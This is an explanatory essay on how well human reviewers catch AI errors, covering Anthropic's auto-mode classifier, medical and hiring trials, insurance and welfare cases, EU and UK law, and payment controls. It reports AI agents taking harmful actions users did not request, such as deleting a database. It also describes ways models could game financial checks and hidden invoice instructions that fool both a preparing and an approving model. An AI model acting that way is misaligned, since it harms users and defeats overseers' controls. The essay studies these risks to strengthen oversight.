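The table shows roughly how much a person adds after an automatic check. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused 6 of them, or about 5 per cent. If the two checks had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Their overall detection rate, though low, therefore overstates what they would have added, because they mostly noticed commands that the classifier also flagged.

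Anthropic had a product decision to justify, and users who interrupt the agent less also get more work out of it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own files. The experiment also did not count harmless commands that the classifier would have blocked. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* provides some evidence on this. The classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic concedes there that handing approval to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action carefully.

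Evidence from real use supports the experiment's result but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests wear people out. He points to the 11 per cent of dangerous commands that the classifier would have let through, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its data provide strong evidence against asking a person to approve every small step, but little evidence about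 how well a person would review one important decision with time to examine it.

### Why reviewers miss so much

Reviewers may become less careful when errors are rare. If 2 per cent of the foundation's nine hundred drafts a year are faulty, an officer who reads them all will see 18 bad ones, or about one every three weeks. Biro and colleagues suspected that a run of good drafts had made their physicians less vigilant. The decline in Anthropic's experiment fits that explanation, though tiredness would have the same effect. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong and found no clear difference in how people judged the next seven, but ten screens may be too few for a habit to form.

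Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and a reviewer given a draft sees the draft's answer first. A doctor who reads a child's symptoms without a draft has to ask what could cause them, while a doctor shown a plausible draft about stomach viruses can ask the easier question of whether it sounds reasonable. Only five of the 20 physicians in Biro's study flagged that draft.

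A popular explanation for why language models are especially hard to check is that fluent text inspires confidence, but Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly. It can't explain everything, since most of Biro's physicians also missed the misspelled medicine. Beck's participants were much better at catching mistyped numbers, perhaps because they had one value to check and a table to check it against, while a doctor reading a whole message has neither.

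**Reviewers are short of time.** Biro and colleagues describe physicians so overextended that they welcome any technology that promises relief. But more time alone may not make reviewers more accurate. Across all of Beck's participants, total time barely correlated with accuracy. After adjustment for other factors, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct values.

**Reviewers may not have the evidence they need.** In most of these experiments, reviewers had the image, case description or table in front of them, but an officer who sees only the extracted form has to trust it or look for the application. Some errors also can't be detected from a single case. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before outsiders evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays. It had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and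 about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors could not have worked out these rates from individual alerts.

**Refusing can be difficult or pointless.** All these experiments let people refuse freely, so they cannot show what happens when a manager expects approvals or a refusal starts an argument with another department. The extra typing in Beck's experiment was a very mild form of that pressure, and even that reduced refusals. The law has begun to require that some reviewers have real authority, which matters most in decisions about people.

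Reviewers may also lose skill over time. A study at four Polish centres looked at colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in patients could explain some of the fall. If the decline in skill is real, a workflow that relies on people to catch the AI's errors may slowly make them worse at it.

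### When does a person improve the result?

Mammography also provides the best evidence in favour of combining people with AI. In the MASAI trial, more than 105,000 Swedish women had their screening images read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. According to Sánchez, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, with no increase in false alarms. These results don't contradict Dratsch's, because wrong suggestions can badly mislead individual readers and the system as a whole can still do better if those suggestions are rare and good ones are easy to check.

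Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for a general pattern across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| The person and AI together, compared with | Average effect (*g*) |
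|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever of the two was better alone | −0.23 |
| The person alone, in tasks where the person was better | +0.46 |
| The AI alone, in tasks where the AI was better | −0.54 |

Supporters of human-AI teams usually quote the first row, which is the right comparison for an organisation whose staff now work without AI. The last two rows are more relevant to an organisation that already has an AI answer and is considering adding a reviewer. These rows suggest that a reviewer who is better at the task than the AI will help, and one who is worse will do harm.

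In two tasks from one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, so for every 100 reviews they overturned four more correct AI verdicts than wrong ones. When identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

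The same problem appeared in a late-2023 trial of GPT-4, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty US physicians had an hour to work on up to six difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92. However, the physicians had to question the model themselves rather than review a finished answer, while the researchers had carefully refined the prompt for the model's solo runs. Even so, most of the model's advantage on these cases did not show up in the physicians' answers.

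Newer trials are more favourable to combining human and AI judgement. In Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. During some of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 per cent of cases if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8 per cent if not, but this difference was not statistically significant. The assistant's manufacturer was involved in the study, and doctors in the comparison group could not look things up as they normally would.

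*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested in real clinics whether specialists were simply adopting a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This gives some further reassurance, because widespread copying would probably have produced a detectable difference, although a few harmful cases might not have.

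The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected mostly predate today's models. As models improve, people will be the weaker party on more tasks, so the last row of the table will apply more often. For the same reason, Jev was a useful checker for a weak model and a harmful one for GPT-6.1 Sol. But a reviewer who is weaker overall may still know something that the model does not. The programme officer may have heard from the clinic last week that it has renewed its registration. A workflow benefits most from such reviewers if they are asked about the things they know and not invited to redo everything else.

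Reviewers can also learn when to trust an AI if they are told how their decisions turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same set of studies and found that only 10 of the 74 included conditions with this feedback. Where people received the AI's explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). Where people received both, the pair tended to do better (*g* = +0.30), though that estimate is uncertain. No study had compared feedback with no feedback directly, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. Still, feedback is easy to provide. The foundation could show each officer which of their approvals later led to a justified complaint.

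### Judging before looking

The obvious defence against anchoring is for the reviewer to reach a view before seeing the AI's answer. The officer would read the clinic's application, write down "eligible" or "not eligible", and only then open the draft. If the two disagreed, someone would examine the case more closely. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which making people think slowly and deliberately counteracted anchoring. Berger and colleagues write that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments is a well-documented way to outperform either alone.

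People who form their own view first still seem open enough to the AI's advice for it to be useful. In a separate experiment by Goh and others, 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions about treatment, and were willing to change their answers after seeing GPT-4's advice. Without prompts, the British screening readers found 71 per cent of the cancers that the AI had missed, which suggests what an independent first look might catch. None of these studies tested answering first in a working office, where a hurried reviewer might write "eligible" on every file before opening the draft. The method also takes nearly as long as doing the job without AI, so it suits a small number of important decisions.

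### Putting the source beside the claim

Beck's experiment is a fair test of how much showing reviewers the source can help, because every participant had the table on the same screen as the claim. Most of them caught wrong numbers, but most missed violations of the rules. Showing the source lets reviewers check the claim against it instead of relying on memory, but they still need to know what to compare.

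If the foundation's screen showed only "$310,000" beside the matching line in the accounts, it would probably reassure the officer and make the omission worse. The screen should show the whole page, including the footnote, and include a specific question, such as whether the clinic is free to spend this money on the dental van. An AI-written explanation is a poor substitute for the page because it can only cover what the model detected. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, explanations without feedback were associated with worse results.

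### Testing the reviewers

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as the researchers did. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which check whether staff depend too heavily on an AI, but cite no evidence that the drills improve performance. Measurement is still useful on its own. The physicians in Biro's study trusted the drafts while missing two-thirds of the ones that contained errors, and they would not have discovered this in their ordinary work.

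The number of planted errors needs to be fairly large. If the foundation plants 20 errors over a year and an officer catches 14, the measured detection rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 48 and 85 per cent. Pooling several officers' results gives a better estimate of how well the process works, and it is fairer because it does not single anyone out on little evidence. The planted errors should also resemble real ones. Beck's participants would have scored well on a test made up only of wrong amounts, and their trouble with rules would have been missed.

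Planting errors makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual, so the measured catch rate is probably too high. The software also has to remove every planted error that a reviewer misses before the file goes any further, or the test itself will put errors into the finished work.

### Reviewing plans instead of steps

Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of single actions, which suggests that people engage more with plans. A plan is easier to understand than a line of code, and it arrives before the work starts, so reviewing it doesn't interrupt anything. But these rates don't show how many errors users caught. Many users presumably rejected a plan because they preferred a different approach, and Anthropic did not plant dangerous plans to see how many people noticed.

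A plan also covers only what the agent expects to do. A plan for the routine task at PocketOS probably would not have mentioned deleting the database. Plan review therefore works best with limits that the agent cannot override, such as payment software that blocks any payment not on the approved list.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

If reviewers' attention is limited, a workflow can reserve it for the cases most likely to be wrong. In auto mode, which works roughly this way, the classifier handles routine actions, Claude looks for a safer route when the classifier blocks one, and the user takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. MASAI also rationed human attention, using AI to score each woman's images for risk and then sending most of them to one radiologist instead of two.

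*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more direct test, a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with serious errors planted in the recommendations for three of them. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. In the earlier trial with 44 physicians, wrong advice had lowered scores by about 14 points after adjustment, so the added information may have recovered around half of such a loss, though the two trials used different models.

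The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light also brought in three extra checkers, in addition to directing attention. Those checkers will sometimes make the same mistake as the first model, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could leave the physician less suspicious than no light would.

Some arithmetic shows when this kind of sorting pays off. Suppose that 45 of the foundation's nine hundred drafts are wrong. An officer who reads all of them and finds a third of the errors, like Biro's physicians, catches 15. Now suppose that the workflow sends the officer only the 90 most doubtful drafts, which include 27 of the wrong ones, and that with more time for each the officer finds 80 per cent. The officer then catches about 22, with a tenth of the reading. In general, sorting catches more errors if

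share of errors sent to the reviewer × detection rate on those cases > detection rate when reading everything

At these detection rates, the sorting has to pick out at least 42 per cent of the wrong drafts. The 80 per cent is an assumption, and an organisation would have to measure its own rate by planting errors.

The other 18 wrong drafts in the example go out unread because the models did not mark them as doubtful. Such cases do occur, since Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimous and wrong. The foundation can look for them by adding a random sample of the supposedly safe drafts to the officer's pile, without marking which ones they are. A sample of 50 from the remaining 810 would have about a two in three chance of containing at least one of the 18.

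## What happens in decisions about people?

The foundation's officer decides about charities, but hospitals, employers and welfare offices use similar workflows to decide about individuals, who seldom learn which step went wrong. The evidence is best in medicine, where researchers have compared AI alone, clinicians alone and several ways of combining the two.

### Five doctors played by one model

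*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which a single language model plays a panel of five doctors and diagnoses a case in rounds. One doctor ranks the most likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. After each round, the panel asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.

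The main test consists of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The panel starts with a two- or three-sentence summary of each case. Another model has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific question or test order.

*Science* published a newer version of the study in October 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* that MAI-DxO running on GPT-5 got 83.2 per cent of the cases right, while generalist physicians with reference works and the internet got 36.1 per cent. But GPT-5 without the panel got 78.9 per cent, so most of the lead over the physicians came from the model rather than the panel.

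| Version | Model alone | With the panel | Extra cases solved, out of 304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one panel (2025) | 78.6% | 81.9% | 10 |
| o3, several panels combined (2025) | 78.6% | 85.5% | 21 |
| GPT-5, one panel (2026) | 78.9% | 83.2% | 13 |

Thirteen extra cases are about a fifth of those that GPT-5 got wrong by itself, which would matter a great deal to those patients. The evidence for a gain from one panel is weaker than it looks in the table, because the 10 extra cases for o3 were not statistically significant, though the gain from combining several panels was. The average gain across models was 11 percentage points. Weaker models benefited more, which is expected from the arithmetic of gates because they leave more errors to correct.

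The "model alone" also asked questions and ordered tests, so neither column of percentages shows how a model does with a single request. The comparison measures what the five roles added, not what gathering information added. In a study of 21 models reported by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time when given all the relevant information about a patient. They did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing the diseases worth testing for. A single request may therefore be enough once somebody has collected the right facts, but collecting them is much of a doctor's work.

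Some of the panel's advantage may also come from better instructions. The model working alone received a short, generic prompt, while Microsoft designed the panel with help from physicians.

The panel had a clearer effect on cost. With o3, it cut the estimated cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 a case. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. o3 alone focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered tests including a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel included poisoning as a possibility in the first round, and reached the right diagnosis through a question to the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmatory tests, for a total of $795. In the *Science* version, though, the panel with no budget limit spent more than the physicians, $5,431 against $4,725. A stricter budget cut the panel's spending to $2,241,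 with 80.9 per cent accuracy.

The physicians worked alone, although a hospital would usually bring specialists into cases this hard. Every patient in the hard set had a disease, so the test could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose disease in a healthy person. All 15 authors work for Microsoft and own its shares. The panel also has no independent check, because the same model plays all five doctors, including the one who proposes the leading theory and the one who argues against it. A gap in the model's knowledge therefore affects all five.

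Microsoft plans a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), researchers will compare the system's assessments with evaluations that physicians make independently. This design keeps the physicians from anchoring on the AI's answer.

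### Letting AI check the clinician

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual order. Its clinicians examined patients and made their own decisions, then AI Consult, a system built on GPT-4o, reviewed those decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, reports the results.

AI Consult ran in the background while clinicians filled in the patient's record. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a possible danger. Clinicians could choose whether to read a yellow alert, but they had to look at the explanation for a red one before continuing. The clinician still made the decision in every case.

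The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated a sample of records from clinicians with and without AI Consult. Those with it made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. They avoided about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits.

After installing the software, Penda saw the improvement only once it had trained its staff, sent colleagues to encourage use of the tool, and tracked how often clinicians left a red warning unresolved. The clinicians with AI Consult also began to trigger fewer red warnings, which suggests that they learned from the earlier ones. The Polish colonoscopy study found the opposite, a loss of skill.

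Better records did not clearly lead to better health. About 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group later said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result. Even so, the order of the steps is promising, because a clinician who has already written down a diagnosis cannot anchor on the AI's. A mistaken warning takes up some time, but it does not replace a correct decision unless the clinician accepts it.

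### One radiologist or two

Breast screening in much of Europe already had a review workflow before AI. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently and discuss the case if they disagree. This is expensive because the great majority of women screened have no cancer.

The MASAI trial used AI risk scores from 1 to 10 to decide which examinations got a second reading. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

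Screening in the AI group found more cancers, but some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The MASAI trial therefore also followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. This result met the trial's aim of showing that the new procedure was no worse.

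Many of the errors that the workflow misses show up later as interval cancers. Most organisations never count the errors they miss, because they don't get a confirmed answer two years later about a rejected job applicant or a patient with a wrong note. MASAI could measure the whole system, including any cancers that radiologists missed because the AI had left them unmarked. It can't show how the AI would perform without a radiologist, because at least one person read every set of images.

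### The note that a clinician signs

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The usual reassurance is that a clinician signs every note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined what the clinician would be signing. The researchers ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations were recordings and scripts, with no real patients.

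Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, looking for a different kind of failure in most of the searches, and proposed 13,678 errors. A filter removed the less important ones, leaving 5,898. Two models from different companies then compared each with the transcript and tried to refute it, and a third model settled disagreements. Only 618 findings passed this check, many of them duplicates, and 31.3 per cent of the notes contained at least one. Clinicians then judged samples of the findings without knowing which had passed. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12.

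Many of the failures concerned allergies and medicines, and others were fabrications. Two of the scribes described physical examinations that were impossible because the consultations took place by telephone. In one of these calls, the clinician said they could not examine the patient, but the note still included an examination of the patient's rash. Two scribes also recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

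The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in many clinics would supply names and dates. If invented identities and dates are not counted as errors, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8 per cent.

The rate depends heavily on how strict the checker is. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model more lenient instructions, it confirmed 79.0 per cent of a sample of proposed errors instead of 9.3 per cent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 per cent of the sampled notes contained a failure. The 31.3 per cent figure is near the bottom of that range and may be too low. The physician also reviewed nine proposed errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all nine genuine. If a hospital compares two scribes by their makers' published error rates, any difference may therefore be due more to the checkers than to the scribes.

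Clinicians' own notes are also imperfect. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), compared 98 notes by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, most often a missing fact. Not all of these are mistakes, because a concise note can leave things out on purpose. But an AI draft can have many faults and still be no worse than the clinician's note it replaces.

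The census covers notes just before clinicians review them, so it does not show how many errors would remain after signing. At the census rate, a clinician who signs 25 notes a day would see about eight faulty ones. If the clinician missed two-thirds of them, as physicians did with faulty message drafts in Biro's experiment, about five would enter patients' records every day. Unlike Biro's physicians, signing clinicians have the advantage of having been at the consultation, but it shrinks if they leave the notes until evening. An automatic second check would probably help more with invented examinations than with a missing allergy, because AI reviewers seem to find omissions harder to detect. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the seven planted errors that every system missed were all omissions.

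### Five résumés and a recommendation

Recruiters usually know an applicant only from the file. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested how people choose between applicants when a biased AI advises them.

In the study, 528 people recruited online made choices in 1,526 hiring scenarios for 16 occupations, ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each scenario, the participant saw five men's résumés and picked three men to interview. Four of the men were equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. The fifth man was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. Names and memberships of community groups indicated race.

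The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, which let them control how biased the recommendations were. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations favoured either group, participants favoured it too. With severely biased recommendations, they followed the AI in up to 90 per cent of cases. Some participants were influenced even though they rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant.

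People who reviewed the AI's recommendations chose candidates with slightly less bias than the AI did alone, but with much more bias than people who chose without AI. An employer could make a fair process unfair just by adding AI recommendations, and its records would still show that a person made every decision.

Taking an implicit association test before looking at the résumés reduced the effect. The test measures how quickly people link words with social groups, and participants who took it first were 13 per cent more likely to select candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. That is a modest improvement, and the experiment does not show how long it would last in an office where people screen applicants every day. The participants were also not choosing real colleagues, and professional recruiters might resist the advice more or less than they did.

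A reviewer looking at one shortlist is also unlikely to notice the bias, because every recommended candidate in the experiment could do the job. The pattern shows only in the totals. Under a rule of thumb that US regulators have long used, a selection process needs a closer look if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, if an employer interviews 30 per cent of white applicants and 18 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.6, which is below the four-fifths threshold. Someone has to calculate this ratio across hundreds of decisions, which is a separate task from approving shortlists.

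### A hundred hours for 300,000 claims

The clearest documented case of nominal review comes from the American health insurer Cigna. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes a system called PxDx. It checked whether the tests and procedures on a claim were ones Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If they weren't, the system passed the claim to a company doctor, who could sign off denials in batches without opening the patient's file.

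Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PxDx was ordinary software, not a language model, but the review step had the same weakness as any other approval queue. Cigna objected that the system sped up payment for common procedures and did not prevent anyone from getting care, because the review took place after treatment, but patients could still receive the bill.

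No amount of diligence could have made this review real without more doctors or fewer claims. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the condition as a simple inequality:

number of cases × time each case needs ≤ reviewers' available time

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, or the full working time of about 47 doctors over the two months. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that quality falls as the inequality gets harder to satisfy. When promotion leaves examiners with less time for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. A shortage of time can push reviewers toward whichever decision takes less work, which is granting for patent examiners and was denying for Cigna's doctors.

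### Michigan checks its fraud findings again

Review corrected many errors in Michigan, but only after they had harmed people. In 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. For almost two years it could find someone guilty of fraud without an official examining the case. The penalty could reach four times the amount in dispute, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

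After lawsuits and pressure from politicians, the agency reviewed its decisions. Of 22,427 findings the software had made alone, 93 per cent turned out not to involve fraud. The agency also reviewed 31,206 findings in which its staff had played some part, and about 44 per cent of those were wrong.

The difference suggests that human involvement helped, though the staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Human involvement was still far from an adequate safeguard. The second review was more thorough than the first, but the agency also now had a reason to doubt its own findings, and reversing one no longer looked like an obstacle to the day's work. Michigan repaid about $21 million, but by then some claimants had gone bankrupt or lost their homes.

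Appeals can correct errors sooner, if people use them. KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, examined private Medicare insurers' decisions on whether to approve treatment in advance. In 2023 these insurers refused 3.2 million requests in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those. Appeals therefore changed fewer than one in ten refusals, because nearly nine in ten were never challenged. The unchallenged refusals were probably wrong less often, since people are more likely to appeal when their case is strong. AI did not make all of the refusals.

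### What the law asks of a reviewer

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

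Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid giving people these rights by adding a nominal human review. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that approach in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the review it had evidence of was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

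Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice considered the step before the human decision in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated a score, which a bank then used to decide whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hiring tool whose recommendations recruiters follow nine times in ten, though a court would have to examine how the particular employer used it. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

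These rulings concern the rights of the person affected, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals more with the reviewer. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority they need, and to support them. Both articles apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include hiring and access to public benefits. They apply from August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as many medical devices.

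Britain changed its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the changes took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things about someone. The Act allows solely automated decisions in more circumstances than the GDPR does, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation making the decision must tell the person about it and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

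The British approach at least removes one reason to pretend that a person made the decision. An employer that can lawfully reject applicants by software, but must offer them a human review afterwards, gains less from having someone click through all the rejections first. The approach also relies more on people knowing that they can object, and the American figures on appeals suggest that most will not object.

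### Who takes the blame?

Legal duties of oversight can also harm the reviewer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crushes in a collision to protect the driver. The operator, who may have had little real control, takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

AI scribes could easily produce such a case. Suppose a note omits a drug allergy, the clinician signs it at the end of a long day, and another doctor prescribes the drug. The record would include the clinician's signature, but not the scribe's error rate or the hospital's decision to allow thirty seconds to review each note.

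Green (2022) extends the objection to policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies expect. Requiring oversight also does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use and shifts responsibility away from the officials who bought it. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works.

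The experiments on human reviewers mostly support Green's factual claim for fast, repetitive approvals. They support it less well for decisions like those in MASAI, where skilled people examined the evidence themselves. It would be a mistake to drop human review from breast screening because insurance doctors reviewed claims with little scrutiny.

Defenders of a named reviewer have a different purpose in mind, which is to give people who have lost a job or a benefit someone who can listen to new facts, explain the decision and change it. Software can accept a form, but a claimant whose circumstances don't fit the form needs someone with the authority to consider them. In Michigan, when no official had examined a fraud finding, the claimant had nobody who could explain why the state believed it.

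This is a good argument for having a reviewer whom people can reach, but a weaker one for holding that reviewer responsible for the original error. The organisation can remain liable for the decision, while the reviewer has the power to reverse it and answers only for how they handled the case. A clinician would still be at fault for ignoring a visible allergy warning, but not for missing an error when given thirty seconds and no transcript. In that case, the complaint would go to whoever set the time limit.

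Article 26 goes some way towards this by making the organisation responsible for the overseer's training, authority and support. But neither Article 26 nor the British test of meaningful involvement sets a minimum time per case or a detection rate that a reviewer must be able to reach. An organisation could give its reviewers a course and the formal power to refuse, and still send them more cases than they can read.

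## What happens when the task moves money?

A payment is usually easier to check than a diagnosis or a shortlist, because some record shows what the payer owes. Finance departments built their controls around such records long before AI. Most of those controls still work when a model does the clerk's job, but only if the reviewer checks the payment against the record rather than the model's description of it.

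### What each control is for

| Control | Error or fraud it targets | How it can fail when models do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties between the person who prepares a payment and the one who approves it | A clerk who invents a supplier, or makes an honest slip | Both models misread the same document or follow the same hidden instruction in it |
| Three-way matching of the invoice, the purchase order and the record of goods received | Bills for goods that nobody ordered or received, and wrong prices or quantities | A model that can edit the order changes it to fit the invoice |
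| Reconciliation of the books with an outside record, such as a bank statement | Missing, duplicate or invented entries | A model adds an entry to make the totals agree |
| Limits on the size of a payment | A single large loss | An agent makes many small payments |
| Audit trail | Concealment, and disputes over who did what | The log shows the payment but not the prompt or the text that the model read |

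An agent matching invoices has to use current records. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of AI agents, one task is to match six supplier invoices line by line and post only those that agree completely. In one variation, a correction for rejected goods arrives partway through, and an invoice that used to match no longer does. Reconciliation can involve conflicts within a single document. In *FinBalance* (2026), a test of accounting across several documents, the mismatches include a bank statement whose closing balance disagrees with its own list of transactions.

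Separation of duties deters fraud partly because a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice, who might refuse or report the plan. That deterrent disappears when one model prepares a payment and another approves it. A hidden instruction in an invoice to change the supplier's bank details may fool both models, since both read the invoice. Ordinary mistakes can also get through when both models make the same error.

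Dividing access still works, however. If the agent that prepares payments cannot release money or edit the supplier list or the approver's rules, its mistakes can become payments only if something else also fails. Two agents that share an account and permissions lack this protection, even if they have different roles.

A second model can still catch errors. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system that extracts data from suppliers' invoices and matches them with a company's recorded expenses. Separate checking agents caught three extraction errors that would otherwise have left values missing from critical fields in tidy tables. The later steps would still have run normally and produced a plausible match rate. Because this was a single demonstration with three catches, it does not establish what share of errors such agents detect.

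### The contracts marked "munchable"

In March 2025, a software engineer named Sahil Lavingia wrote an AI script to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk, and had no experience in health care or government. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and Lavingia finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica obtained the code and prompts and asked experts to examine them.

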